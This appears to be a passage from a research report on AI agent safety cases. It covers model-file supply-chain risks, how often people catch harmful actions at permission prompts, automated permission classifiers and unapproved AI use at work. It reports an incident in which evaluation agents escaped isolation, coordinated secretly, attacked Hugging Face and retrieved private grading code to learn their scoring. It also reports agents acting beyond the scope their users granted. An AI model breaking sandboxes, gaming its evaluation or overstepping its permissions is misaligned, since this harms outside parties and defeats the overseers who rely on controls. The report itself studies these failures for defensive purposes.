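Nearly all of them recommended retrieval, in which a system looks up relevant documents before the model answers, but only one reported using it. Some proposed fine-tuning, which is further training on an organisation's own data, but none had done it. Almost everyone thought that running a model on the organisation's own computers would easily prevent data leaks, yet 19 reported using commercial cloud services at work. One security chief also had a problem with staff sending data to private email accounts so they could use ChatGPT.

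This gap is only partly due to carelessness, since some interviewees said their teams lacked the data and expertise for fine-tuning. Retrieval and fine-tuning mainly make answers more accurate, so a team without them may still have good access limits. The gap between advice and practice on hosting is more relevant to access, though a company can also protect its data in a commercial cloud. The study can't show how common these gaps are, because the interviewees were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, who described their own practices.

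The same interviews suggest that people adopt safeguards that fit what they already do. One manager's team already gave every customer a separate server, so its AI tools were separated in the same way. Interviewees considered measures against data leaks the most practical because these measures extended existing routines. A developer whose safety case depends on a customer's settings might therefore do better to ask for something that customers already do for other software.

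In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied models that people download from Hugging Face. These model files can contain hidden code that runs when a program opens them. A security scanner had flagged 16,977 models for this or a similar danger. The researchers found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in public code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects, and 657 in applications that people had put online through Hugging Face.

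None of the recurring patterns found in 1,156 files that used the flagged models included a check of where a model came from or whether someone had tampered with it. The conditions that did appear in the code served practical purposes, such as checking whether the program had already downloaded the model.

Nguyen and colleagues also counted the places where a program could trigger the weakness that the scanner had flagged. They found 533 places where opening a model file could run hidden code. In 272 of them, the programmer used a loading function that offered no safeguard. In the other 261, the programmer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. Responsibility therefore falls about equally on the people who wrote the loading tools and the people who used them.

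Attackers could not necessarily exploit all 5,040 projects. The flagged model that appeared most often is one Hugging Face provides for automated tests, and many of the projects may never run in a real product. The sample also leaves out careful programmers who checked a flagged model and rejected it, since they would have no reason to mention it in code. And a search for common patterns will miss checks that only a few projects perform. A developer therefore can't use the study to estimate what share of all deployers skip these checks.

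Public warnings and optional safeguards leave many gaps. Programmers who use ordinary software packages have tools that warn them about known weaknesses, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for AI models. They also found that many tools rely on the same few functions to download and open models. Safer defaults in those functions would protect many projects, including those whose programmers never think about the problem.

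### When the developer configures the system

A developer that takes over a setting from its customers can also get it wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated. The agents broke into Hugging Face, and California later sued OpenAI over the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation would score them.

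OpenAI's own computers were also affected. In *AI #195* (2026), thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of five agents that built on other agents' work on July 19. The five ran commands on the company's research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

OpenAI was both developer and deployer here, so a careless customer can't explain the failure. It also had far more expertise than the 38-person firm in Voroshilov's simulation. A safety case therefore can't assume that isolation works merely because a competent organisation set it up. The break-in doesn't show that a typical customer's isolation would fail as badly, though, because a cybersecurity evaluation gives agents a reason to look for weaknesses, and few businesses run 1,200 agents on such a task.

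Broken limits are hard to notice because they can look like working ones. During the pilot phase, Voroshilov found that the simulation's search tool ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that mistyped one received the whole database's records as if they were the filtered results. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the outside partner had described an environment as having no internet access when it was connected.

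Before an agent starts work, the deployer can check its isolation by using the agent's account to try to reach systems that should be closed to it. The deployer can repeat the test whenever the setup changes. A small firm could do this too if the developer or a consultant gave it a list of connections to try.

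## Human review: how often people catch a harmful action

An agent that can do useful work can usually also do damage, even with narrow permissions, so many products use permission prompts. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed one by default before most commands and file changes. A safety case that relies on these prompts assumes that people reject dangerous actions, and several studies from 2026 provide evidence of how often they do.

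### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a folder of customer records. To prevent the loss, the programmer has to see the command before it runs, understand what it will delete, be willing to refuse it even if that delays the work, and stay this careful after hours of harmless requests. Review fails if any of these is missing, so a safety case needs evidence for all four.

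*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out similar conditions for anyone who oversees an AI system, partly to clarify the EU's legal requirement for such oversight. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, fitting intentions and self-control. Self-control includes being able to stay attentive, so a job fails this condition if it is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. If that is right, a developer can't make up for a dull job by reminding users to concentrate.

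A prompt may also show too little for anyone to judge the action. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a command that normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project determines what it deletes. In one project it removes only temporary files, and in another it removes the source code and the project's entire history. The prompt looks the same in both cases, so even an attentive programmer couldn't tell them apart without opening that file.

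*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. (Some reports involved both.)

### The study with 1,053 testers

The most direct measurement appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

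Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how well the figure applies to ordinary work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so they had no code or customers of their own to lose. Programmers on a real project would probably be more careful, though they might also be more rushed. The commands in the study were also clearly dangerous, and real users might miss a larger share of subtler ones.

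The decline over a session may also reflect differences between testers. Those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read each one, so if the study inserted some commands late, the people who saw them may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it chose at random when to insert each command, or whether the decline was similar for fast and slow testers.

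Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing prompts with auto mode. It did not publish the list of commands. It also did not say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

In the published counts, people refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier let through. If people and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, we would expect about 16 refusals. A safety case that multiplied the two miss rates would therefore overestimate the protection from using both.

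People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant as it handled a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who reviewed every action separately blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

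Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session lasted about 11 minutes, and participants should have refused more than a third of the actions. In real work, dangerous requests are much rarer and the prompts are harder to read. Some of Yan's participants may also have approved the $12 travel insurance because they wanted it, not because they overlooked it. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but a developer can't assume that a detection rate measured in one setting will hold in another.

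### How people handle their own prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that they are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and one who reads none of them approves 100%.

A more informative figure is that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts a task. Users are clearly willing to refuse when they have something readable to consider. But the 39% is not a detection rate either, since many of them probably reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they see a danger.

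The settings are stronger evidence, because a person can't refuse a prompt that never appears. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python program, which in practice allows almost anything.

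Some of those users may have run the agent on an isolated computer where it could do little harm, and Anthropic doesn't say how many. But a safety case that relies on prompts would have to exclude those users' sessions or show that something else protects them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, with no involvement from the companies that sell the agents. It found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, such as reading passwords and other secrets (21%) or connecting to the internet or outside services (36%).

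Developers who review an agent's code closely don't necessarily review its actions closely. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Reviewing actions matters because reading the finished code won't reveal that the agent copied a password along the way.

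Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavier use explains little of this gap, which remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

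One habit associated with closer review was inspecting diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes to a file. Developers who did this less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets without looking closely. Diffs may give developers something definite to check, or careful developers may be more likely to inspect them.

In the same survey, only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. All the answers were self-reported by volunteers, nearly two-thirds of them in the United States, and the researchers discarded most of the 583 submissions as careless, duplicated or otherwise unusable. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is among all developers.

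Interviews help explain the pattern. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that people adjust their scrutiny to how much they trust the agent, how important the task is and how little time they have. The researchers warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since users may approve because they are tired rather than satisfied. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

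### Reviewing finished code

People get a second chance to catch an agent's mistake when the agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it is added to a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether reviewers become less demanding as they see more pull requests from AI agents. They studied 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests.

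When the researchers sorted the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience at the time, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced tenth to 42.4% in the most experienced. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. A simpler comparison of each person's earlier and later reviews shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Over time, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

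Yu and colleagues ruled out some innocent explanations. Pull requests didn't get shorter, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. They think the best explanation is habituation under a growing workload, where reviewers check less after a run of good experiences.

But they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, and all four of the main agents received updates that year. Yu and colleagues give some weight to the fall in comments, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something wrong, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. Researchers could test the explanations by planting known faults in pull requests and checking whether experienced reviewers miss more of them.

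Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, probably because the queue was longer and not because they spent more time reading. Whatever the cause, a safety case shouldn't assume that reviewers will keep performing as they did in their first month.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People who stop reading prompts may still be supervising the agent. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its agents. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, new users of Claude Code let it run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

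Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* presents the rise in interruptions as people learning when to step in. That is plausible, since an experienced user may supervise better by watching the whole task than by approving fifty small steps. But the rise doesn't establish it, because interruptions would become more common without approval prompts even if people paid no more attention than before. A user who approves each action can object at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt, while a user who sees no prompts can object only by interrupting.

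Interrupting also works better when a problem develops slowly. A programmer can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes a database may finish within a second. In the survey of 203 developers, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

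*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that the default settings required manual approval, so some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users changing the settings to give Claude more independence as they learned what it could do. Anthropic also couldn't reliably group API customers' requests into sessions, so its findings on interruptions cover only its own product.

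### Replacing the prompt with a classifier

If people refuse so few dangerous commands, a developer could have an automated system review commands instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, and its *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in one popular code editor. This changes who the safety case depends on, because a user who keeps the default settings now gets a reviewer that doesn't get tired. Users can still switch auto mode off.

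Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the first version of auto mode, from March. A fast filter checks each risky action and passes anything suspicious to a slower stage that reasons about it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

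Anthropic published error rates for that version. The version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

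In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user might say "clean up the PR", and the agent would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic described auto mode as an improvement on having no checks but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

Later results look better. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode and may have chosen auto mode for safer tasks, so auto mode may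 not have caused the difference.

Independent tests have been much less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 deliberately vague requests, such as an instruction to clean up old files without saying whose. In April, auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because it allows edits to files inside the project without review. As a result, 36.8% of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier. Even among the actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far.

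In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions (13 of 24), Qwen Code's approved 80% (28 of 35), and OpenAI Codex's approved 93% (78 of 84). Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the results don't rank the products.

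Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks are so different. Yang and colleagues found a more specific reason for the failures. In 132 of 143 cases, nothing in the request or in the output of the agent's tools stated the rule that the action broke. When they added one sentence stating the permitted scope, miss rates on the same actions fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with that sentence included, none attempted an out-of-scope action.

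The single sentence in the system prompt of Voroshilov's simulated firm had a similar effect. An automated reviewer therefore means a user doesn't have to pay close attention to every prompt, but it works much better if the deployer has written down what the agent may do. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the test's answer key, so a real deployer's instructions would probably be less complete.

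An automated checker may not follow a rule even when it is clearly stated. In one run with the rules stated, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. A checker, like a person, may also lack information about what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* proposes a system that addresses this by first running each command on a disposable copy of the workspace. On tasks with harm hidden inside an ordinary-looking tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with this system, compared with at least 35.3% with six existing systems. The system can't undo anything that has left the copy, such as a sent email, so it blocks network access.

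None of these independent tests measured how well people would judge the same actions. A user knows which files they meant, and the classifier may lack that information, but the user's knowledge helps only if they read the prompt.

### Keeping people for the decisions that matter most

Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers rely on. This makes sense if such reviews are rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe because each extra request uses some of the reviewer's attention.

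But fewer prompts won't be enough if the reviewer doesn't know why an action needs a decision. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model handled eight harmless actions itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Users still approved 46% of those seven. The prompts didn't explain that these actions went beyond the task.

A company could instead require a second person to approve a database deletion, and show that person which records would disappear and whether a backup exists. The evidence on plans and diffs suggests that people do better with something concrete to judge. None of these studies tested such a procedure, so a safety case would need its own measurements.

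### From 90% to 13.6% in a safety case

An invented company shows how much the assumed quality of review matters. Its agents propose 100 harmful actions a year, each of which would cost $10,000 if it ran. The company's safety case sets a limit of $250,000 a year. The expected loss is:

L = N × D × (1 − c × e)

N is the number of harmful actions proposed, D is the damage from each, c is the share that reaches a reviewer, and e is the share of those that the reviewer stops. If all 100 actions reach a reviewer who stops 90%, ten get through and the expected loss to the company is $100,000, well within the limit. With the same agent but a reviewer who stops 13.6%, about 86 get through and the expected loss is $864,000, more than eight times as high.

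| Assumption about review | Share stopped | Expected loss per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stop 90% of what they see, and see everything | 90% | $100,000 | Yes |
| People stop 90%, but a quarter of actions skip the prompt | 67.5% | $325,000 | No |
| People stop 59.6%, as in Yan's study | 59.6% | $404,000 | No |
| People stop 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study | 13.6% | $864,000 | No |
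| People stop 13.6%, and a quarter of actions skip the prompt | 10.2% | $898,000 | No |
| Classifier stops 83%, as in the 52 real cases | 83% | $170,000 | Yes |
| Classifier stops 46%, as with vague requests in November | 46% | $540,000 | No |
| Classifier stops 92%, as with the scope stated | 92% | $80,000 | Yes |

The company needs review to stop at least 75% of harmful actions. Real programmers could be three times as careful as the paid testers and still fall far short of that. The safety case also fails with excellent reviewers if a quarter of the harmful actions never reach them. This is roughly what would happen if 25% of sessions skipped the checks and harmful actions were spread evenly over sessions.

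The formula treats each harmful action as a separate event. If an agent needed five visible steps to do damage, a reviewer with a 13.6% chance of stopping each step would have a 52% chance of stopping at least one. This assumes the reviewer judges each step independently, but someone who has just approved four steps may well approve the fifth.

A deployer could measure its own rate instead of borrowing one of these, by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally showing its staff a harmless imitation of a dangerous prompt. If they refused 27 out of 30, the observed rate would be 90%, but the true rate could still be as low as 74%, just under what this company needs. If they refused 54 out of 60, the true rate could be as low as about 80%, and the result would support the company's assumption for as long as the prompts and the workload stayed the same.

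## Unapproved use at work: how common it is and what it undermines

A company can't have anyone review an agent's actions if it doesn't know that its staff are running the agent. Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 found that half or more of workers use AI tools that their employer hasn't authorised, a practice called shadow AI. The employer sets no permissions for these tools and keeps no logs of their use. The developer's controls often still apply, though, so the surveys don't show that uncontrolled use is the norm.

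### Three meanings of "unsanctioned"

Suppose an accountant pastes a client's financial records into ChatGPT from a personal account, although the firm bans chatbots. The request still reaches OpenAI's servers, where classifiers screen it, and OpenAI can suspend the account. The firm, however, can't see the conversation or check what the accountant does with the answer. A safety claim that relies on the firm's logs, access limits or reviewers therefore fails for this use, while a claim about the developer's filters still holds.

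Unapproved use may even let the developer see more. When an employee switches from a Claude business account with zero data retention to a personal account, Anthropic has more evidence for its misuse monitoring, but the employer has less.

Staff can also use unapproved AI without looking for it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about critical infrastructure, lists common sources of unapproved AI, including personal accounts and AI features in software that a company already owns. The uses it lists include support for operational decisions, where an unreviewed mistake could do more damage than one in an email.

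"Unsanctioned" can also mean that someone breaks the developer's terms, for example by buying access from a reseller that opened its accounts under false names. The classifiers still screen the requests, but the developer's claims no longer hold about identity checks, bans and who can get a less guarded version of a model. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes relays, which offer a developer's model under a different web address, and includes four in its catalogue of AI services. A company may have good reasons to run its own relay, so a relay doesn't prove that anyone has broken the terms.

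Employees can follow their employer's rules and still break the developer's terms. For example, a start-up might approve Claude for all its staff and have them use it to build a competing frontier model, which Anthropic forbids.

Finally, a person can run a downloaded model on a laptop. No request leaves the machine, so a safety case's claims about developer-run controls don't hold. The employer may still have control. For example, a hospital could approve a local model, log its use and decide which records it can open. But if an employee runs the model secretly, only that employee controls it.

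| What the user escapes | Example | Controls that can still work | Safety claims that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's rules | A secret personal ChatGPT account | The developer's classifiers, monitoring and bans | The deployer logs use, limits access and reviews the work |
| The developer's terms | Access from a reseller with false accounts | The developer's classifiers; the employer's controls, if it knows about the tool | The developer knows its users, and bans slow attackers down |
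| Any developer's reach | A downloaded model on a laptop | The employer's controls, if it knows about the tool | Any claim that relies on developer-run controls |

Canale and Soulis point out that most agents let the user switch to a relay or a local model by changing a single setting. A company that approves an agent therefore does not necessarily control which model the agent uses.

### Where the two-thirds figure comes from

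Two TechRadar stories from June 2026, *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* (Hale, 2026) and *'Intentionally hide using AI'* (Udinmwen, 2026), reported that about two-thirds of office workers use unauthorised AI tools at work. Both relied on the same survey, so the second story does not confirm the first. Wakefield Research ran the survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for managing AI agents and automated workflows.

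PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents who had ever used AI for work had done so despite believing that company policy did not allow it. In April, Wakefield surveyed 1,250 office professionals outside IT in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million.

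PagerDuty (2026) left the words "among those who had ever used AI for work" out of its press release, and so did the headlines. The full report doesn't give the size of that group. It puts the share of respondents who regularly use AI for work at 46% in one place and 63% in another. If at least 46% of respondents had ever used AI for work, then between 30% and 66% of all respondents had used an unauthorised tool at least once.

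Of those who broke the rules, 48% reported formal consequences such as a warning or disciplinary action. This is also hard to believe, because it would mean employers had formally punished nearly a third of everyone who had used AI for work. Perhaps some respondents counted a general reminder about policy, or answered carelessly. In the same survey, 87% thought their company's leaders trusted employees to work out which AI tools suited them best, so managers may have tolerated some of the forbidden use.

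### What 88% of decision-makers suspected

In September 2026, Turbotic, an automation software company, surveyed more than 1,000 senior decision-makers in Britain who work on their companies' AI projects. Decision Marketing's *Shadow AI ‘out of control’ in marketing departments* reports that 88% of them believed that staff somewhere in their organisation used AI without approval. More than a quarter had not heard the term "shadow AI" before the survey.

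Such a belief can be correct even if very few people use unapproved tools. If each employee independently had a 1% chance of using one, a company with 200 staff would have at least one such employee 87% of the time. The 88% is therefore compatible with unapproved use by almost everybody or by one person in a hundred.

In another survey, Censuswide asked 500 British managers, directors and executives for the design studio Studio Graphene, and 48% knew or suspected that employees used unapproved tools, according to Workplace Insight's *Use of unauthorised AI sparks security and compliance concerns for businesses* (2026). The figure was 54% at companies with more than 250 employees. Turbotic's figure may be higher partly because it surveyed people who work on AI projects, whose companies probably use more AI of every kind.

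### Why employees' answers differ

Some surveys measure whether people have ever used an unapproved tool, and others measure how often. In October 2025, Censuswide surveyed 2,003 British employees for Microsoft, which sells its own workplace assistant. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and that 51% "continue to do so every week". The 51% may refer to all employees or only to the 71%, in which case about 36% of all employees use such tools weekly. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) cites a survey by the office technology company Ricoh, which found that half of workers use unapproved tools every month.

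Employees also can't accurately report unapproved use unless they know the rules. TrustedTech, which resells Microsoft software, surveyed 2,000 employees in Britain and the United States, and 48% admitted using unapproved tools, according to TechCentral.ie. About another 14% used AI without knowing whether their employer had approved it, according to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*.

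Onrec's *Rise of ‘Shadow AI’ sparks security and compliance concerns among UK businesses* reports that 34% of the companies in the Studio Graphene survey had no formal policy on AI. The careers site Resume Now found in May 2026 that 76% of 1,020 workers used AI tools they had found for themselves, and that 41% had received no tools, training or guidance from their employer. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) presents this as unsanctioned use, but many of these workers may not have broken any rule. The distinction matters less for a safety case, because an employer that has never thought about a tool isn't monitoring it either.

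A survey with more managers in its sample will also report more unapproved use. TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security* reports that 65% of senior decision-makers use unapproved tools, compared with 31% of the people they manage. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites a survey of American employees by the news site Cybernews, in which the figures were 93% for executives and senior managers and 59% overall. Managers also make the rules and often handle the most sensitive documents, so a company whose ordinary staff comply may still have a serious gap in compliance.

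### Surveys with less to sell

Many of these sponsors sell products that would help with the problem. They also choose the questions and which answers to publicise, though this doesn't make their results false. Official sources add little. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September 2026 that unapproved use was likely to persist, but it relied on Microsoft's 71% figure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The British government also commissioned a survey of 3,500 businesses in 2025, but interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology, who may not know what colleagues use in secret. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* acknowledges that the results can't provide insights into shadow AI.

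The best independent evidence comes from Germany. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey of about 9,800 employees from the second half of 2024, weighted to represent the German workforce. The survey, which the Federal Ministry of Labour helped to fund, found that 64% of employees used AI at work at least occasionally and 20% often or always. Only about a third of users said their employer had introduced the AI tool that mattered most to them.

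By that measure, about 43% of German employees mainly used a tool that their employer had not introduced. Fewer than a quarter of them used AI often, so only about 10% of all employees were frequent users who had found their own main tool. Even some of these frequent users may not have been breaking rules, since an employer may know about a tool and not object. The survey also counted translation programs such as DeepL as AI. Only about one in ten people the researchers contacted took part, and AI use has grown since 2024.

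For a larger international study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 32,000 workers in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 and asked directly about breaking rules. They found that 58% intentionally used AI at work. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) reports that 44% of employees had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. The news story KPMG cites describes this as a share of workers who use AI, which would make it about a quarter of all workers. The 44% also includes people who misused an approved tool, for example by entering data they were supposed to keep out of it.

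### What network records and device scans show

Measured data doesn't rely on people to remember and disclose what they do. The security company Netskope analysed its customers' network traffic from October 2024 to October 2025. BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025* reports Netskope's finding that 47% of the people who used generative AI at work did so through personal accounts, including people who also used a company account.

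The 47% is a share of generative AI users, and Electronics Media reports that only 15% of workers used generative AI in a given month. Multiplying the two gives about 7% of all workers, far below the survey results. But Netskope can't monitor phones on mobile networks, and half of the people in PagerDuty's survey had used AI for work on personal devices, so 7% probably underestimates total personal use. It does fit Arntz and colleagues' finding that frequent use was much rarer than occasional use.

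An unapproved agent on a company laptop is a bigger concern than a chatbot because it acts with the employee's privileges. Canale and Soulis cite data on nearly 10,000 developer environments from Snyk, which sells security tools for programmers. About 51% of the developers had installed at least one MCP server, a program that gives an agent extra tools. Snyk found that some of these servers were missing from the companies' central inventories. But the 51% includes developers whose servers were approved, and a server may be missing from an inventory only because the employer keeps poor records.

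To help employers find such agents, Canale and Soulis built a program that scans Windows computers every hour. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, and it detected all of them in most runs. In a separate test, about one scan in three detected an agent that ran only now and then. The program also missed agents that ran very briefly or connected through an unlisted relay. They have not yet used it to measure how common unapproved agents are in real companies.

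| Evidence | Who it covers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty, April 2026 | Office staff at large companies who have used AI for work | Ever used AI against what they believed was policy | 66% |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | British employees | Ever used an unapproved consumer tool | 71% |
| TrustedTech, in TechCentral.ie | British and American employees | Admit using unapproved tools | 48% |
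| Resume Now, in Human Resources Director | Workers | Use tools they found themselves | 76% |
| Turbotic, in Decision Marketing | British decision-makers on AI projects | Believe someone in the organisation uses unapproved AI | 88% |
| Studio Graphene, in Workplace Insight | British managers and executives | Know or suspect that employees do | 48% |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | Workers in 47 countries, probably only those who use AI | Used AI in a way that broke policy | 44% |
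| Arntz and colleagues, 2024 | German employees | Main AI tool not introduced by the employer | about 43% |
| Netskope, 2024–25 | Workers at Netskope's customers | Use a personal AI account in a given month | about 7% |

### Whether bans and approved tools change behaviour

The NCSC thinks simply banning AI tools is unlikely to work, because staff turn to them when approved tools don't meet their needs or the rules are unclear (CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*). This is plausible, and it fits the earlier example of staff who sent data to private email accounts so they could use ChatGPT. But much of the evidence about bans comes from people predicting their own behaviour. In TrustedTech's survey, 28% of senior decision-makers said they would keep using unapproved AI even if their organisation banned it and might discipline them (Compare the Cloud's *Senior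 leaders drive shadow AI risk, not junior employees, TrustedTech research finds*). A ban might stop many of the other 72%.

Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) reports a figure from the monitoring company Teramind that 48% of employees would keep using AI after an outright ban. The evidence for this figure is weaker still, because the only sample the article describes is 300 security leaders, whose answers don't show what employees would do. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model by Bello and Hastings in which a ban leaves about as much risk as basic measures do, but the result depends on the model's assumptions about how people react.

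The evidence for approved tools is somewhat better. Among the generative AI users in Netskope's data, the share with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while the use of company-approved accounts rose (TechCentral.ie). But the share of workers who used generative AI tripled from about 5% to 15%, so the share of all workers who used personal accounts rose from roughly 4% to 7%. The share who used only company accounts grew from about 1% to 8%.

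Most of the new users seem to have chosen approved accounts, but the number of people on personal accounts still rose. The totals can't show whether anyone gave up a personal account after getting an approved one. Nine in ten of Netskope's customers also blocked at least one AI application, so blocking may have contributed to the change.

Approving an AI tool doesn't guarantee that staff will use the company's version of it, or use only that tool. In a Sapio Research survey of 2,000 people in Britain and the United States for the security company BlackFog, 34% admitted to using free versions of tools their company had approved (Rowe, *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’*). In PagerDuty's survey, 44% had used AI to get around the limitations of approved tools. In Microsoft's survey, 41% of employees used consumer tools because they already relied on them at home, while only 28% did so because they lacked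 an approved alternative (Workplace Insight, *Most people now use unapproved AI tools despite security and privacy risks*).

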